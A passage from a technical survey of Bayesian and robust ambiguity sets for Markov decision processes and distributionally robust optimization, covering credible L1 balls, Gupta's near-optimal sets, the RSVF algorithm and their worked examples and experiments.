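2. Average them to get the centre of the ball.
3. Compute the L1 distance of each sample from the centre and sort the distances.
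4. Take the 1 − δ/(SA) quantile of the distances as the radius.

Apart from sampling error, the L1 ball for each state-action pair contains the true transition vector with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). By the union bound, the vectors for all pairs lie in their balls together with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Each ball is the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that meets the requirement for its pair.

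The correction for many pairs makes each ball larger. With 50 states, two actions and δ = 5%, each pair may fail with probability 0.05%. For a normally distributed error, the 5% tail begins 1.645 standard deviations from the mean and the 0.05% tail begins at 3.29, so the margin doubles. Little of this increase comes from slack in the union bound, since the exact level is 0.0513% if the pairs are independent under the posterior. The conservatism comes from requiring every set to contain its true vector at once and then taking the worst vector in each. Independent errors in different states partly cancel in the true return, but the rectangular worst case adds them. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier attempts to reduce this effect by limiting how many parameters may deviate from their averages.

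Estimating such small tails also takes many samples. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 per state-action pair. In their model of a pest population, with 20 states, two actions and δ = 10%, an average of 2.5 of these samples fall outside each ball. In the 50-state example, the average would be half a sample, so the radius would be little more than the distance to the farthest sample. Petrik and Russell assume the planner can draw enough samples to make the sampling error negligible.

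In experiments, the credible ball's advantage over the distribution-free ball depended on the problem. Petrik and Russell found only a slight improvement on RiverSwim, a small test problem in which an agent swims against a current, when the prior carried little information. They had already shrunk the distribution-free balls by treating transitions missing from the data as impossible. The improvement was larger in the pest problem, where the prior encoded a model of population growth. Lobo and colleagues compared policies by the 5% quantile of their return over held-out posterior samples. In an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, this quantile was 370 with the credible ball and 0 with the distribution-free ball. In their version of RiverSwim, it was 67.3 with the credible ball and 51.5 with the distribution-free ball.

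Both balls were still too conservative. In Petrik and Russell's simulations, the lower bounds from both balls never exceeded the true return, although the target allowed this in 5% of data sets, or 10% for the pest problem.

### An example with three next states

The excess appears even in a problem with a single uncertain transition, where no union bound is needed. Behzadian and colleagues introduced this problem, and Lobo and colleagues reworked it. The system moves from its starting state to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior for the three transition probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), with mean (0.476, 0.476, 0.048), and δ is 0.2.

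From 100 posterior samples, Lobo and colleagues obtained an L1 radius of 0.277. Nature can therefore move 0.1385 of the probability to the third state, raising that state's probability, p₃, from 0.048 to 0.186. The return is 0.25 − 1.25p₃, so the worst-case return is 0.017. Lobo and colleagues give 0.025, using a rounded worst-case vector of (0.50, 0.32, 0.18).

The true percentile has a closed form. Under this posterior p₃ follows a Beta(1, 20) distribution, so the probability that it exceeds x is (1 − x)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives

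x = 1 − 0.2^(1/20) ≈ 0.077,

and the return that the system reaches with 80% probability is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, or about 0.153. Lobo and colleagues print 0.17. The difference is about what one would expect from an estimate based on 100 samples, which has a standard error of about 0.012 here.

An exact 80% guarantee is 0.037 below the mean return of 0.190, while the credible ball's guarantee is 0.173 below it. The ball's guarantee of 0.017 holds with a probability of 98.4%, far above the 80% the planner required. Most of this excess conservatism comes from the first two states. The posterior standard deviation is 0.107 for each of their probabilities and 0.045 for p₃. The ball must be wide enough to cover the uncertainty about how probability divides between the first two states, although they have the same reward. Nature can then use the whole radius to change p₃. Reshaping the ball can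 remove part of the excess, and a set that need not contain the true vector can remove the rest.

The distribution-free ball gives an even lower worst-case return. If the posterior came from a uniform prior and 18 observed transitions, nine to each of the first two states, the radius for this single pair is √((2/18) · log(8/0.2)), or 0.64, and the worst-case return is −0.15.

### The case for credible regions

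The credible region works with any posterior that the planner can sample from. Petrik and Russell mention Dirichlet posteriors and general-purpose samplers such as Stan and JAGS. The planner can also switch to another distance without proving a new concentration inequality. Behzadian and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, which share information between similar states and can work even with far fewer observations than states. A distribution-free ball, by contrast, contains every probability vector when a state-action pair has no observations. The credible region has these advantages over distribution-free sets, but smaller Bayesian sets can share them because they can use the same posterior samples.

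A credible region can also be interpreted without reference to a policy, as a list of models that the data have not made implausible. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) uses this interpretation. For each location, the planner keeps a posterior over several possible types of threat, and the credible set contains the types that are still plausible. A fixed rule turns each credible set into a rectangular set of transition probabilities. As observations rule out types, the sets shrink and the policy becomes less cautious. An expert can check every type if the list is short. An L1 ball is a cruder list because it can include implausible models. In the Dirichlet example, it includes a vector with p₃ = 0.186, although the posterior probability that p₃ is at least that large is only 1.6%.

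The strongest argument for requiring the region to contain the true model is that one region then serves every policy and every purpose. The lowest and highest returns over the region enclose the true return of any policy, so the same 1 − δ event gives the planner an upper bound as well as a lower one. The planner can also compare a new policy with the one already in use, or change the rewards, without building a new set. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) still starts from this kind of containment, for problems with much more general state spaces. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) combine several nested regions, each with its own confidence level. Their planner maximizes the expected return under the most adverse distribution consistent with those levels, and they show that this reduces to a standard robust MDP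 with a single set.

Smaller sets can lose this flexibility. For the machine's owner, a set containing only p = 0.741 gives the same lower bound of 3.00 as the credible interval from 0.741 to 1. But suppose a repair firm receives a fee, one period later, when the machine breaks down. The firm's expected discounted fee is 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p) times the full fee, which falls as p rises. At p = 0.741 this is 70% of the fee, but the true p is higher with probability 95%, so 70% is not a safe lower bound for the firm. Over the credible interval, the firm's worst case is p = 1, where the machine never breaks and the firm earns nothing, so the interval gives a valid bound for the firm as well as the owner.

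## Gupta's result on the smallest sufficient set, 2015 to 2019

A general answer to the question of containment came from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a neighbouring field that mostly studies one-stage problems, in which the planner decides only once. For example, a shop may have to order stock without knowing the probability distribution of demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes an ambiguity set as a family of distributions consistent with the available information. As in a robust MDP, the planner optimizes for the worst case in the set.

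Gupta studied how small such a set can be in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, submitted in 2015 and published in 2019. Specialists in classical robust optimization already knew that a set could give a probabilistic guarantee and still be much smaller than a confidence region, but they had not defined the smallest possible set or measured how much larger the usual sets were. Gupta did both, using a Bayesian guarantee that is weaker than containment.

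### A separate guarantee for each decision

Suppose the unknown distribution depends on a vector θ of d parameters, and let ρ(x, θ) be the return of decision x. A planner with ambiguity set 𝒫 announces the return level y for decision x only if ρ(x, θ) ≥ y for every θ in 𝒫. Gupta's condition, posterior feasibility, is that

for every such x and y, Pr(ρ(x, θ) ≥ y | data) ≥ 1 − δ.

A credible region satisfies a stronger condition:

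Pr(for every such x and y, ρ(x, θ) ≥ y | data) ≥ 1 − δ.

The only difference is that "for every" is now inside the probability. Posterior feasibility applies to each decision separately. With δ = 5%, each decision's bound may be false in 5% of models, and these models can differ between decisions. The credible region guarantees that all the bounds are true together in 95% of models.

The machine from the earlier examples, whose survival probability p has the posterior Beta(10, 1), shows the difference. For a distribution with two outcomes, Gupta proves that the smallest sufficient set is the interval between the lower and upper δ-quantiles, which here runs from 0.741 to 0.995. The worst case for the owner is p = 0.741, with a return of 3.00. The worst case for the repair firm, which earns a fee when the machine breaks, is p = 0.995, with an expected 4.4% of the fee. Each bound holds with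 95% probability. The interval contains p with only 90% probability, because the owner's bound is false when p is below 0.741 and the firm's is false when p is above 0.995. This doesn't affect either party, since each relies on only one bound.

A planner usually chooses the decision after looking at the data, often by comparing an enormous number of alternatives. This does no harm in a Bayesian analysis, because the posterior probability is conditional on the data, and the data determine which decision the planner's algorithm returns. Posterior feasibility covers every pair of a decision x and a value y, including the pair the algorithm returns. The number of alternatives compared does not change the posterior probability that this x returns at least y.

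More exactly, Gupta proves that the guarantee still holds for the chosen decision if that decision is independent of θ given the data. An algorithm that uses only the data, perhaps with some random numbers, meets this condition. A planner can violate it by using a second data set to break a tie between equally good decisions without updating the posterior. In an extreme case, an adviser who knows p tells the planner whether to act as the owner or as the repair firm, always picking the one whose bound is false if there is one. Each bound still fails in only 5% of models, but the planner now relies on a false bound in 10% of them. The failure rate also doubles in a similar example that Gupta constructs with a normal posterior. With a 95% credible region, the adviser would find a false bound in at most 5% of models.

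### The Gaussian case

The saving grows with the number of uncertain parameters. Suppose the posterior for θ is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and a decision with weights v has the return v·θ. By Delage and Mannor's formula for Gaussian rewards, its 5% VaR is v·μ − 1.645√(vᵀΣv). The lowest value of v·θ over the ellipsoid

(θ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − μ) ≤ k²

is v·μ − k√(vᵀΣv). With a radius of k = 1.645, the worst case over the ellipsoid is therefore exactly the VaR, for every v and any number of parameters. Delage and Mannor's cone program therefore already avoided the cost of containment.

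A credible ellipsoid must be larger. The left-hand side of the inequality has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so k² must equal the 95% quantile of that distribution.

| Parameters (d) | Sufficient radius | Credible radius | Probability that the sufficient ellipsoid contains θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.96 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.645 | 2.45 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.645 | 4.28 | 1.2% |
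| 100 | 1.645 | 11.15 | practically 0 |

With ten parameters, the sufficient ellipsoid excludes the true θ almost 99% of the time and has about 1/14,000 of the credible ellipsoid's volume, yet it gives a valid 95% bound for every linear return taken separately. The error in θ, measured in posterior standard deviations, is a vector of ten independent parts with a typical length of about √10, or 3.16, so the true θ usually lies far outside a radius of 1.645. But the error along any one direction is a single standard normal variable, which exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time.

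The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a planner is considering funding ten independent projects, and the posterior for the value of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The total has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so its 5% VaR is 4.80. The worst case over the credible ellipsoid is −3.53, and a planner who relied on it would reject the projects, even though the probability that the total is below −3.53 is less than one in 100,000.

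### When a smallest set exists

Gupta first restates posterior feasibility geometrically. A closed convex set gives a valid bound for every linear return exactly when each half-space that contains the set has posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. The set is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it can have a far lower probability than any one of them, whereas a credible region must itself have probability 1 − δ.

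A smallest set would have to lie inside every other convex set that meets the guarantee, and with limited data there may be no such set. Suppose a distribution has three outcomes, the posterior is uniform over the possible probability vectors, and δ = 20%. Decision A costs 1.15 in the first outcome, 0.85 in the second and nothing in the third. Decision B has the first two costs swapped. For each decision, the expected cost is at most 0.887 with probability 80%. The set of all probability vectors under which A's expected cost is at most 0.887 meets the guarantee, and so does the corresponding set for B, so a smallest set would have to lie inside both. A third decision costs the average of A and B, which is 1 in the first two outcomes and nothing in the third. Over any set inside both, its expected cost is at most 0.887, but the bound that holds with probability 80% is 0.894, so no set inside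 both can meet the guarantee.

Gupta proves that a smallest set exists exactly when the quantile of v·θ is a convex function of v. The quantile is convex for a normal posterior but can be non-convex for a Dirichlet posterior with three or more outcomes.

The difficulty disappears as data accumulate, because under mild conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Gupta shows that the ellipsoid with radius 1.645, or the corresponding normal quantile for another δ, then becomes essentially the smallest convex set that meets the guarantee. With enough data, enlarging the ellipsoid by any small percentage makes it meet the guarantee, and shrinking it by any small percentage makes it fit inside every other convex set that meets the guarantee. The theorem requires a finite number of parameters, a true θ that is not on the boundary of the possible values,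 and a prior with continuous, positive density around the true θ. The observations need not be independent, and the choice of prior does not affect the limit.

Gupta proves that every credible region eventually extends beyond this ellipsoid in at least one direction, by a factor that approaches or exceeds the ratio of the two radii in the table. The ratio is 2.60 for ten free parameters and 6.78 for 100, and it grows in proportion to √d. A similar theorem holds for frequentist confidence regions. Neither theorem covers every direction, because a region can be narrow in one direction if it is wide enough in others. Gupta proves that the excess does occur in every direction for the standard sets based on relative entropy, chi-squared distance and related measures, which include Iyengar's relative-entropy region.

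### Near-optimal sets for limited data

The benchmark set usually does not meet the guarantee at any finite sample size, so Gupta also constructs sets that meet it exactly. The most general one uses a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. For any posterior, a quantity lies more than √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations above its mean with probability at most δ, so an ellipsoid with this radius always suffices. The planner needs only the posterior mean and covariance, and can estimate them from posterior samples.

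At δ = 5% the radius is 4.36, which is 2.65 times the yardstick. Gupta calls the set near-optimal because this factor does not depend on the number of parameters. A credible ellipsoid with ten parameters has a radius of 4.28, so in large samples the set is smaller than a credible ellipsoid only when there are at least eleven parameters. At δ = 1% the set's radius is 9.95, and it takes about 70 parameters for the set to be smaller than the ellipsoid.

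For Dirichlet posteriors, Gupta found a tighter set. Let μ_i be the posterior mean probability of outcome i and let τ be the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The set contains every probability vector θ with

Σ μ_i log(μ_i / θ_i) ≤ log(1/δ) / τ.

The proof writes the Dirichlet vector as a set of independent gamma variables divided by their sum and applies Markov's inequality to one direction at a time. It never takes a union over directions, so the right-hand side does not depend on the number of outcomes. At δ = 5% it is 3.0/τ. The usual confidence region for n observations has the same shape, but its limit for 50 outcomes is 33.2/n, so matching that size takes about eleven times as much data. Gupta's relative-entropy set is 1.49 times the size of the yardstick at δ = 5% and 1.30 times at δ = 1%. In large samples it is exactly as large as a credible ellipsoid for two free parameters, and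 therefore smaller than one for three or more.

With little data these constants are a poor guide. In the earlier example with three next states, a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior and δ = 20%, the exact 80% guarantee was 0.153 and the credible ball gave 0.017. The relative-entropy set gives 0.029, hardly better than the ball, and the corresponding chi-squared set from Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.077. In large samples the relative-entropy set would be the smaller of the two at this δ, but here the posterior for the bad state is strongly skewed and the order is reversed. Gupta likewise found in simulations that the ranking of the sets can change when there are few observations. The chi-squared guarantee still falls short of the posterior mean return of 0.190 by more than half as much as the credible ball's does, because Chebyshev's inequality must hold for every posterior with the same mean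 and covariance.

### Why the constraint must be concave

So far the returns have been linear in θ. Gupta's theorems apply more widely, to constraints of the form g(θ, x) ≤ 0 where g is concave in θ. If a planner wants the return ρ(x, θ) to be at least y, then g(θ, x) = y − ρ(x, θ), so the return must be linear or convex in θ.

If g is concave, the models with g(θ, x) above any given positive level, all of which violate the constraint, form a convex set. If the decision x satisfies the constraint for every model in the ambiguity set, the two sets do not overlap, so a plane can separate them. These models then lie in a half-space on the far side of the plane, and posterior feasibility for linear functions already limits the probability of that half-space to δ.

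Many common constraints qualify. When the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, expected costs and the probabilities of events such as running out of stock are linear in θ. The CVaR of a loss over outcomes is concave in θ. Limits on the coefficient of variation generally do not qualify, although they can sometimes be rewritten so that they do.

A single convex constraint is enough to remove the advantage. Gupta considers a quadratic constraint that bounds the distance between θ and a fixed point at the centre of the posterior. The bad models surround the ambiguity set, so no single half-space contains them. With ten parameters, the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 would bound the distance at 1.645, which would be false 98.8% of the time. A valid 95% bound is 4.28, the radius of the credible ellipsoid. Gupta proves that in large samples any set that meets the guarantee for this one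 function must exceed the yardstick by the same √d factor as a credible region. The practical advice is to look for a formulation with concave constraints and, if there is none, to reduce the number of parameters.

In an MDP with known transitions and uncertain rewards, the return is linear in the rewards, so the theorems apply directly. When the transitions are uncertain, the return is in general neither convex nor concave in the transition probabilities, so later work on MDPs applied the idea to individual Bellman updates.

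### Choosing among ten equal options

A frequentist cannot treat the chosen decision as fixed, because it changes with the data and tends to be the one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and the planner has one unbiased estimate of each, with a variance of 1. Under a flat prior, the posterior for each value is normal, centred at the estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the option with the highest 95% lower bound and reports that bound, which is the estimate minus 1.645. The reported bound is wrong whenever at least one of the ten estimates exceeds 1.645, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the planner may divide the stake among several options, the failure rate rises to 70%, because the planner can then combine all the options whose estimates are too high.

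For the single machine, the Bayesian bound failed in at most 5.9% of data sets, whatever the true p. The gap between the Bayesian and frequentist guarantees is much wider when the planner selects one of ten options. To restore the frequentist 95% guarantee for the selected option, the planner has to subtract 2.57 standard deviations instead of 1.645, so that all ten bounds hold at once.

The Bayesian guarantee still holds on average over true values drawn from the prior, but a flat prior gives practically no weight to the possibility that ten options are equally good. If the planner had instead used a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior would pull every estimate halfway towards 0, and with ten equal options the announced bound would be false 9.6% of the time instead of 40%. If the true values came from this prior, the failure rate would be exactly 5%, however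 many options there were. Much of the 40% therefore comes from using a prior that does not account for how similar the options are.

Gupta partly reconciles the Bayesian and frequentist guarantees for large samples. If the problem with known θ has a single optimal decision and the constraints are linear in θ, the frequentist probability that the robust decision violates a constraint is at most δ in the limit. The theorem also requires the posterior to become normal, its mean to approach the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the robust decision to converge to the optimal one. The single optimum is essential because, with enough data, it leads the planner to nearly the same decision in every data set, so selection no longer favours lucky estimates.

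Ten equal options violate this condition because all of them are optimal. The failure rate stays at 40% for any sample size, since the errors in the estimates shrink at the same rate as the margins. If one option were better than the rest by 0.1, the theorem would apply, but only in the limit of a very large sample. After 100 observations of each option, an advantage of 0.1 is only one standard error, so the planner often picks a different option.

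### The portfolio experiments

Gupta tested the sets on a portfolio problem under frequentist conditions. The investor divides money among 12 industry portfolios to maximize the expected monthly return, subject to a limit of 3% on CVaR at the 10% level. CVaR here is the average loss in the worst tenth of months, not an average over models. The true distribution was uniform over 72 months of historical returns, from December 2008 to December 2014. In each of 1,000 repetitions, with δ = 10%, Gupta drew a sample from this distribution, computed a portfolio from it, and measured the portfolio's true return and risk.

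An investor who trusted the sample exceeded the risk limit about half the time, even with large samples. The confidence-region sets kept the risk below the limit but often led the investor not to invest. With 300 observations, this happened in 51% of runs for the chi-squared region and in 81% for the relative-entropy region. Gupta's near-optimal sets always led to some investment, kept the risk within the limit in at least 90% of runs, and produced much higher returns. Gupta then kept the number of observations at 300 and varied the number of possible outcomes. The confidence-region portfolios shrank to nothing as the number of outcomes approached 100, whereas the returns of the near-optimal portfolios stayed fairly close to those of the investor who trusted the sample.

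These good frequentist results are partly due to the sets being larger than necessary. At δ = 10%, the smallest sufficient radius is 1.28 in large samples, but the near-optimal radii are about 2.15 for relative entropy and 3 for chi-squared. In the ten-option example, the failure rate would be 65% with a radius of 1.28, 15% with 2.15 and 1.3% with 3. The experiments support the near-optimal sets but do not show how a planner would fare with the smallest sufficient set.

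Gupta also tested a deliberately bad prior that put extra weight on one of the 72 months. With 300 observations, the relative-entropy portfolio broke the risk limit too often only when the prior counted for more than 174 imaginary observations of that month. In a test on historical data from March 1998 to December 2014, with a risk limit of 6%, each portfolio used only the previous 36 months. The near-optimal portfolios earned 0.40% and 0.41% a month, with realized CVaRs of 4.93% and 5.95%. The confidence-region portfolios lost 0.02% and 0.04% a month. The investor who trusted the sample earned 0.52% a month with a CVaR of 8.72%. The near-optimal sets did well here even though their model was wrong, since real returns are not independent draws from the last 36 months.

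### Later sets for one-stage problems

Much of the later work keeps the frequentist containment guarantee but changes the shape of the set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023) use one part of the data to find an approximately optimal decision and the rest to compute an upper bound α on its expected cost. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution under which the expected cost of that decision is at most α. This restricts the distribution in only one direction, so the set can be far larger in volume than a ball, but the resulting worst-case cost is never above α because the planner can always choose the approximate decision.

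α bounds a single number, so it does not depend on the number of outcomes. With 100 observations and a 5% failure probability, Hoeffding's inequality sets α to the sample average plus 12% of the range between the lowest and highest cost. For 50 outcomes, the distribution-free L1 ball lets nature move 43% of the probability to the worst outcome.

Splitting the data also resolves the frequentist objection, because the observations used to compute the bound are not used to choose the direction. In the ten-option example, a planner could choose an option with half of the data and compute its bound with the other half. The margin would be 2.33 times the original standard deviation, compared with 2.57 for ten simultaneous bounds, but the choice would use only half the data. Schuurmans and Patrinos suggest using very little of a small data set for the choice and up to 80% of a large one.

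In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoid splitting the data. Their set contains the distributions under which no feasible decision's expected loss exceeds its sample average by more than a fixed allowance. They start with a bound for each decision separately and widen it until it holds for all feasible decisions at once. The allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N observations, whatever the dimension of the uncertain quantity. A simultaneous guarantee needs a smaller margin when it covers only the decisions that the planner could take. For ten options the margin is 2.57, compared with 4.28 for covering every linear combination of their values, including combinations that no one could choose.

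Recent work on conformal prediction, a method that calibrates prediction sets on held-out data, takes a similar approach. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fits the shape of the set to the planner's loss, then recalibrates the set so that it still contains the true outcome with the required probability. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) does the same for sets of distributions and gives a containment guarantee for finite samples.

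Bayesian work has been less consistent about containment. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) describes a ball large enough to contain the true distribution as possibly too conservative. It proposes the smallest relative-entropy ball that includes at least one distribution with the same optimal decision as the true one. This requirement is weaker than containment and gives no bound on the decision's return. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, return to containment and set the radius so that their sets include the true distribution. The required radius depends on that unknown distribution, so in practice the planner has to estimate the radius. The main gain is computational. On a portfolio problem with 28 stocks, one version of their method was hundreds of times faster than the 2021 approach and about equally robust.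 *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* also keeps to containment and aims for the smallest credible region.

Even a credible region can be far smaller than a distribution-free set. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) compares the two for Wasserstein balls, which measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With n observations, the credible radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In 25 dimensions, the distribution-free radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/25), so halving it takes about 34 million times as much data. But the credible radius depends on the statistical model, so the paper treats it as a calibration based on the posterior, not as a distribution-free certificate.

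Gupta's sets depend on the model in the same way. As Dellaporta and colleagues point out, these sets contain only members of the assumed family of distributions, while the sets from 2025 also include distributions outside it. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related risk, that a fraction of future cases will come from an arbitrary different distribution. Its ambiguity set has to allow for that fraction however much past data the planner has, so it does not shrink to a point as a posterior does.

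## Fitting the set to the value function, 2018 to 2019

Gupta's theorems apply to a single Bellman update, though not to the return of a policy under uncertain transitions, because the update uses each transition vector only once and is therefore linear. Russel and Petrik (2018) used this fact in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* to build rectangular ambiguity sets that need not contain the true model. Petrik and Russell gave a fuller account in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), which also describes the credible balls. They named the method RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions".

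### From all value functions to one

RSVF relies on the lemma from the state-by-state proof of the lower bound. A policy's robust value function v̂ is safe, meaning nowhere above its true value function, if every state s with chosen action a satisfies

min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p·v̂ ≤ p*(s, a)·v̂.

This condition concerns v̂ alone, but a credible ball satisfies a much stronger one. Let α = δ/(SA) be the failure probability allowed for a single state-action pair. The ball for that pair satisfies

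Pr(for every v, min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p·v ≤ p*(s, a)·v | data) ≥ 1 − α.

Petrik and Russell relax this simultaneous guarantee twice. They first move "for every v" outside the probability:

for every v, Pr(min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p·v ≤ p*(s, a)·v | data) ≥ 1 − α.

This separate guarantee for each value function is Gupta's posterior feasibility, applied to one update. Petrik and Russell then drop every value function except the one that the planner actually computes:

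Pr(min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p·v̂ ≤ p*(s, a)·v̂ | data) ≥ 1 − α.

Both steps depend on the Bayesian reading of probability. Given the data, the planner's algorithm returns the same v̂ whichever model in the posterior is true, but the optimal value function of the true model is uncertain because it depends on p*. Petrik and Russell call this distinction subtle but crucial, and state that RSVF does not work when the planner needs a frequentist guarantee. Under the frequentist reading, v̂ varies with the data, which causes the selection problem seen in the example of ten equal options.

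### One half-space for each value function

Suppose first that the planner knows v. Let g(v) be the highest level that p*(s, a)·v reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − α. To estimate it, the planner computes q·v for each posterior sample q of the transition vector, sorts the results and reads off the lower α-quantile. Petrik and Russell then define the half-space

K(v) = all probability vectors p with p·v ≤ g(v).

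They prove that an ambiguity set gives a safe bound at v, with probability 1 − α, exactly when it contains at least one vector from K(v). If it does, the worst case over the set is at most g(v), and p*(s, a)·v is at least g(v) with that probability. Otherwise, the worst case is above g(v), which is by definition the highest lower bound on p*(s, a)·v that holds with that probability.

A set with a single vector is therefore enough when v is known. In the machine example, a working machine has a positive value and a broken one has zero value, so K(v) contains every survival probability up to 0.741, however large the positive value is. This is why the set containing only 0.741 was enough for the owner.

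To cover several value functions, RSVF uses the smallest L1 ball that touches all of their half-spaces. For a collection 𝒱 of value functions, the radius is

ψ = min over p of max over v in 𝒱 of the L1 distance from p to K(v),

and the minimizing p is the centre. A linear program finds both. Unlike the credible ball, this ball does not have to be centred on the posterior mean.

Petrik and Russell's example with three next states, where the posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), shows how the ball grows. With δ at 10% and only this one uncertain pair, α is also 10%. When only the third next state has any value, v = (0, 0, 1), p·v is the probability of that state, and g(v) is 0.288. Similarly, g(v) is 0.154 for v = (1, 0, 0) and 0.096 for v = (0, 1, 0).

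The vector (0.154, 0.558, 0.288) meets the limits for the first and third states, so a set containing only this vector is safe for both those value functions. No vector meets all three limits, because they sum to 0.538 and probabilities must sum to 1. The smallest ball that touches all three half-spaces has centre (0.308, 0.250, 0.442) and radius 0.308. Nature can then take a probability of 0.154 away from any one state, which is just enough to reach that state's limit.

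The fitted ball contains the true vector with probability below 74%, but it gives a valid 90% bound for each of the three value functions. A 90% credible ball around the posterior mean needs a radius of more than 0.43, and its bound for v = (0, 0, 1) is below 0.25, compared with 0.288 for the fitted ball.

The 2018 and 2019 versions differ in what the ball must touch, which affects the quality of the bound. In the 2019 version, the ball only has to touch each half-space. For a single value function, any vector inside the half-space then gives a radius of zero, even one that puts all the probability on the worst next state, for which the bound is safe but needlessly low. The 2018 version requires the ball to touch the boundary, where p·v equals g(v), so with a single value function it always gives the exact quantile.

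### The circular dependence

The planner does not know v̂ in advance, because the right ambiguity set depends on v̂ and v̂ is the solution of the robust MDP with that set. A single set that was safe for every value function separately would remove this problem. The obvious candidate is the set of vectors p that satisfy p·v ≥ g(v) for all v. Petrik and Russell note that this set is optimal under the convexity condition from Gupta's theorem but may not give a safe bound when the condition fails.

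RSVF instead collects value functions as it goes:

1. Choose an initial value function. The 2018 version uses that of the best policy for the posterior mean model.
2. Add the current value function to the collection 𝒱.
3. For each state-action pair, compute the smallest L1 ball that touches the half-spaces of all value functions in 𝒱.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new policy and a new v̂.
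5. Stop if, for every state-action pair, the ball also touches K(v̂) for the new v̂. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the machine example, a working machine has a value of 5.50 under the mean model. The first set contains only p = 0.741, and solving the robust problem lowers the value to 3.00. The half-space for the new value function is the same as before, so the algorithm stops after one round. With three or more next states, a change in their relative values tilts the boundary of the half-space, and the old ball may no longer touch it. In an illustration from slides by Russel and Petrik (2019), the collection starts with (0, 0, 1), then gains (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) before the set passes the test.

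### Why a finished run is safe

The stopping test checks the balls against the value function v̂ that they produced. If every ball touches the half-space for v̂, the one-step bound at v̂ holds for each state-action pair with probability at least 1 − α. By the union bound, all SA one-step bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The lemma then implies that v̂ does not exceed the true value function of the returned policy in any state.

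The earlier guesses affect which v̂ the algorithm returns, but a poor first guess or a long search cannot invalidate the guarantee, because the search uses only the posterior. As with the credible balls, the guarantee does not account for sampling error.

The run is not guaranteed to finish, because each new ball can produce a value function outside the collection, which then requires another ball. Russel and Petrik state that the value functions never increase from one round to the next. Even if that is true, they could keep falling by ever smaller amounts without passing the test. The balls also move, so a pair that has already passed could get a more favourable ball in the next round. Russel and Petrik do not prove that this cannot happen.

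The fallback is the credible ball, which is safe for every value function. The 2018 version stops when RSVF's value function drops below the one from credible balls, since RSVF then has no advantage. The published version switches to credible balls after 100 rounds. Petrik and Russell also mention switching only at the state-action pairs that fail the test. Replacing some of the balls changes v̂, so the planner must solve the robust MDP and run the test again. If the other balls stay fixed, each repeat moves at least one more pair to a credible ball, so the process must end.

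The theorem does not establish how close the bound is to the best possible one. Petrik and Russell point out that the return from receiving the lowest reward at every step would also be a safe estimate. Their evidence that RSVF gives much better bounds than that estimate is experimental.

### The one-step test

The simplest experiment has one state, one action and five possible next states, with known values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior and simulated 200 data sets of each size. They compared five estimates at a 95% confidence level: RSVF, the credible ball, the distribution-free (Hoeffding) ball, a smaller Hoeffding ball that assumes a known ranking of the states, and the posterior mean model, which offers no guarantee.

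The bounds from the credible and Hoeffding balls were too high 0% of the time. RSVF's bound was too high about 5% of the time, the rate the planner asked for, and it was closer to the true value than the bounds from the balls. The mean model's estimate was closer still, but it was often too high.

The 5% rate follows almost directly from the design. With the value function known, RSVF needs only one round, and its bound is the 5% quantile of the posterior for the expected value. The test is more informative about how loose the credible ball's bound is. Suppose all five next states are equally likely and the planner has 100 observations. By a normal approximation, the 5% quantile is about 0.23 below the expected value of 3. The credible ball's bound is about 0.5 below it, because the worst case uses the whole radius to move probability from the best state to the worst. An error that large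 would occur in fewer than one data set in 1,000.

A second one-step problem, modelled on inventory control, has a more informative prior. The current stock is 5, the planner orders nothing, and demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, whose prior is normal and centred on 3. The credible ball was much better than the Hoeffding balls because it could use the prior, and RSVF was better still. The failure rates were almost the same as in the first problem.

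### RiverSwim and the population model

In a full MDP, the planner must also find the value function. Petrik and Russell tested RiverSwim with a uniform Dirichlet prior and 100 repetitions, using the same number of observations from every state. The credible ball barely improved on the Hoeffding balls, but RSVF gave a significantly tighter bound than any of them.

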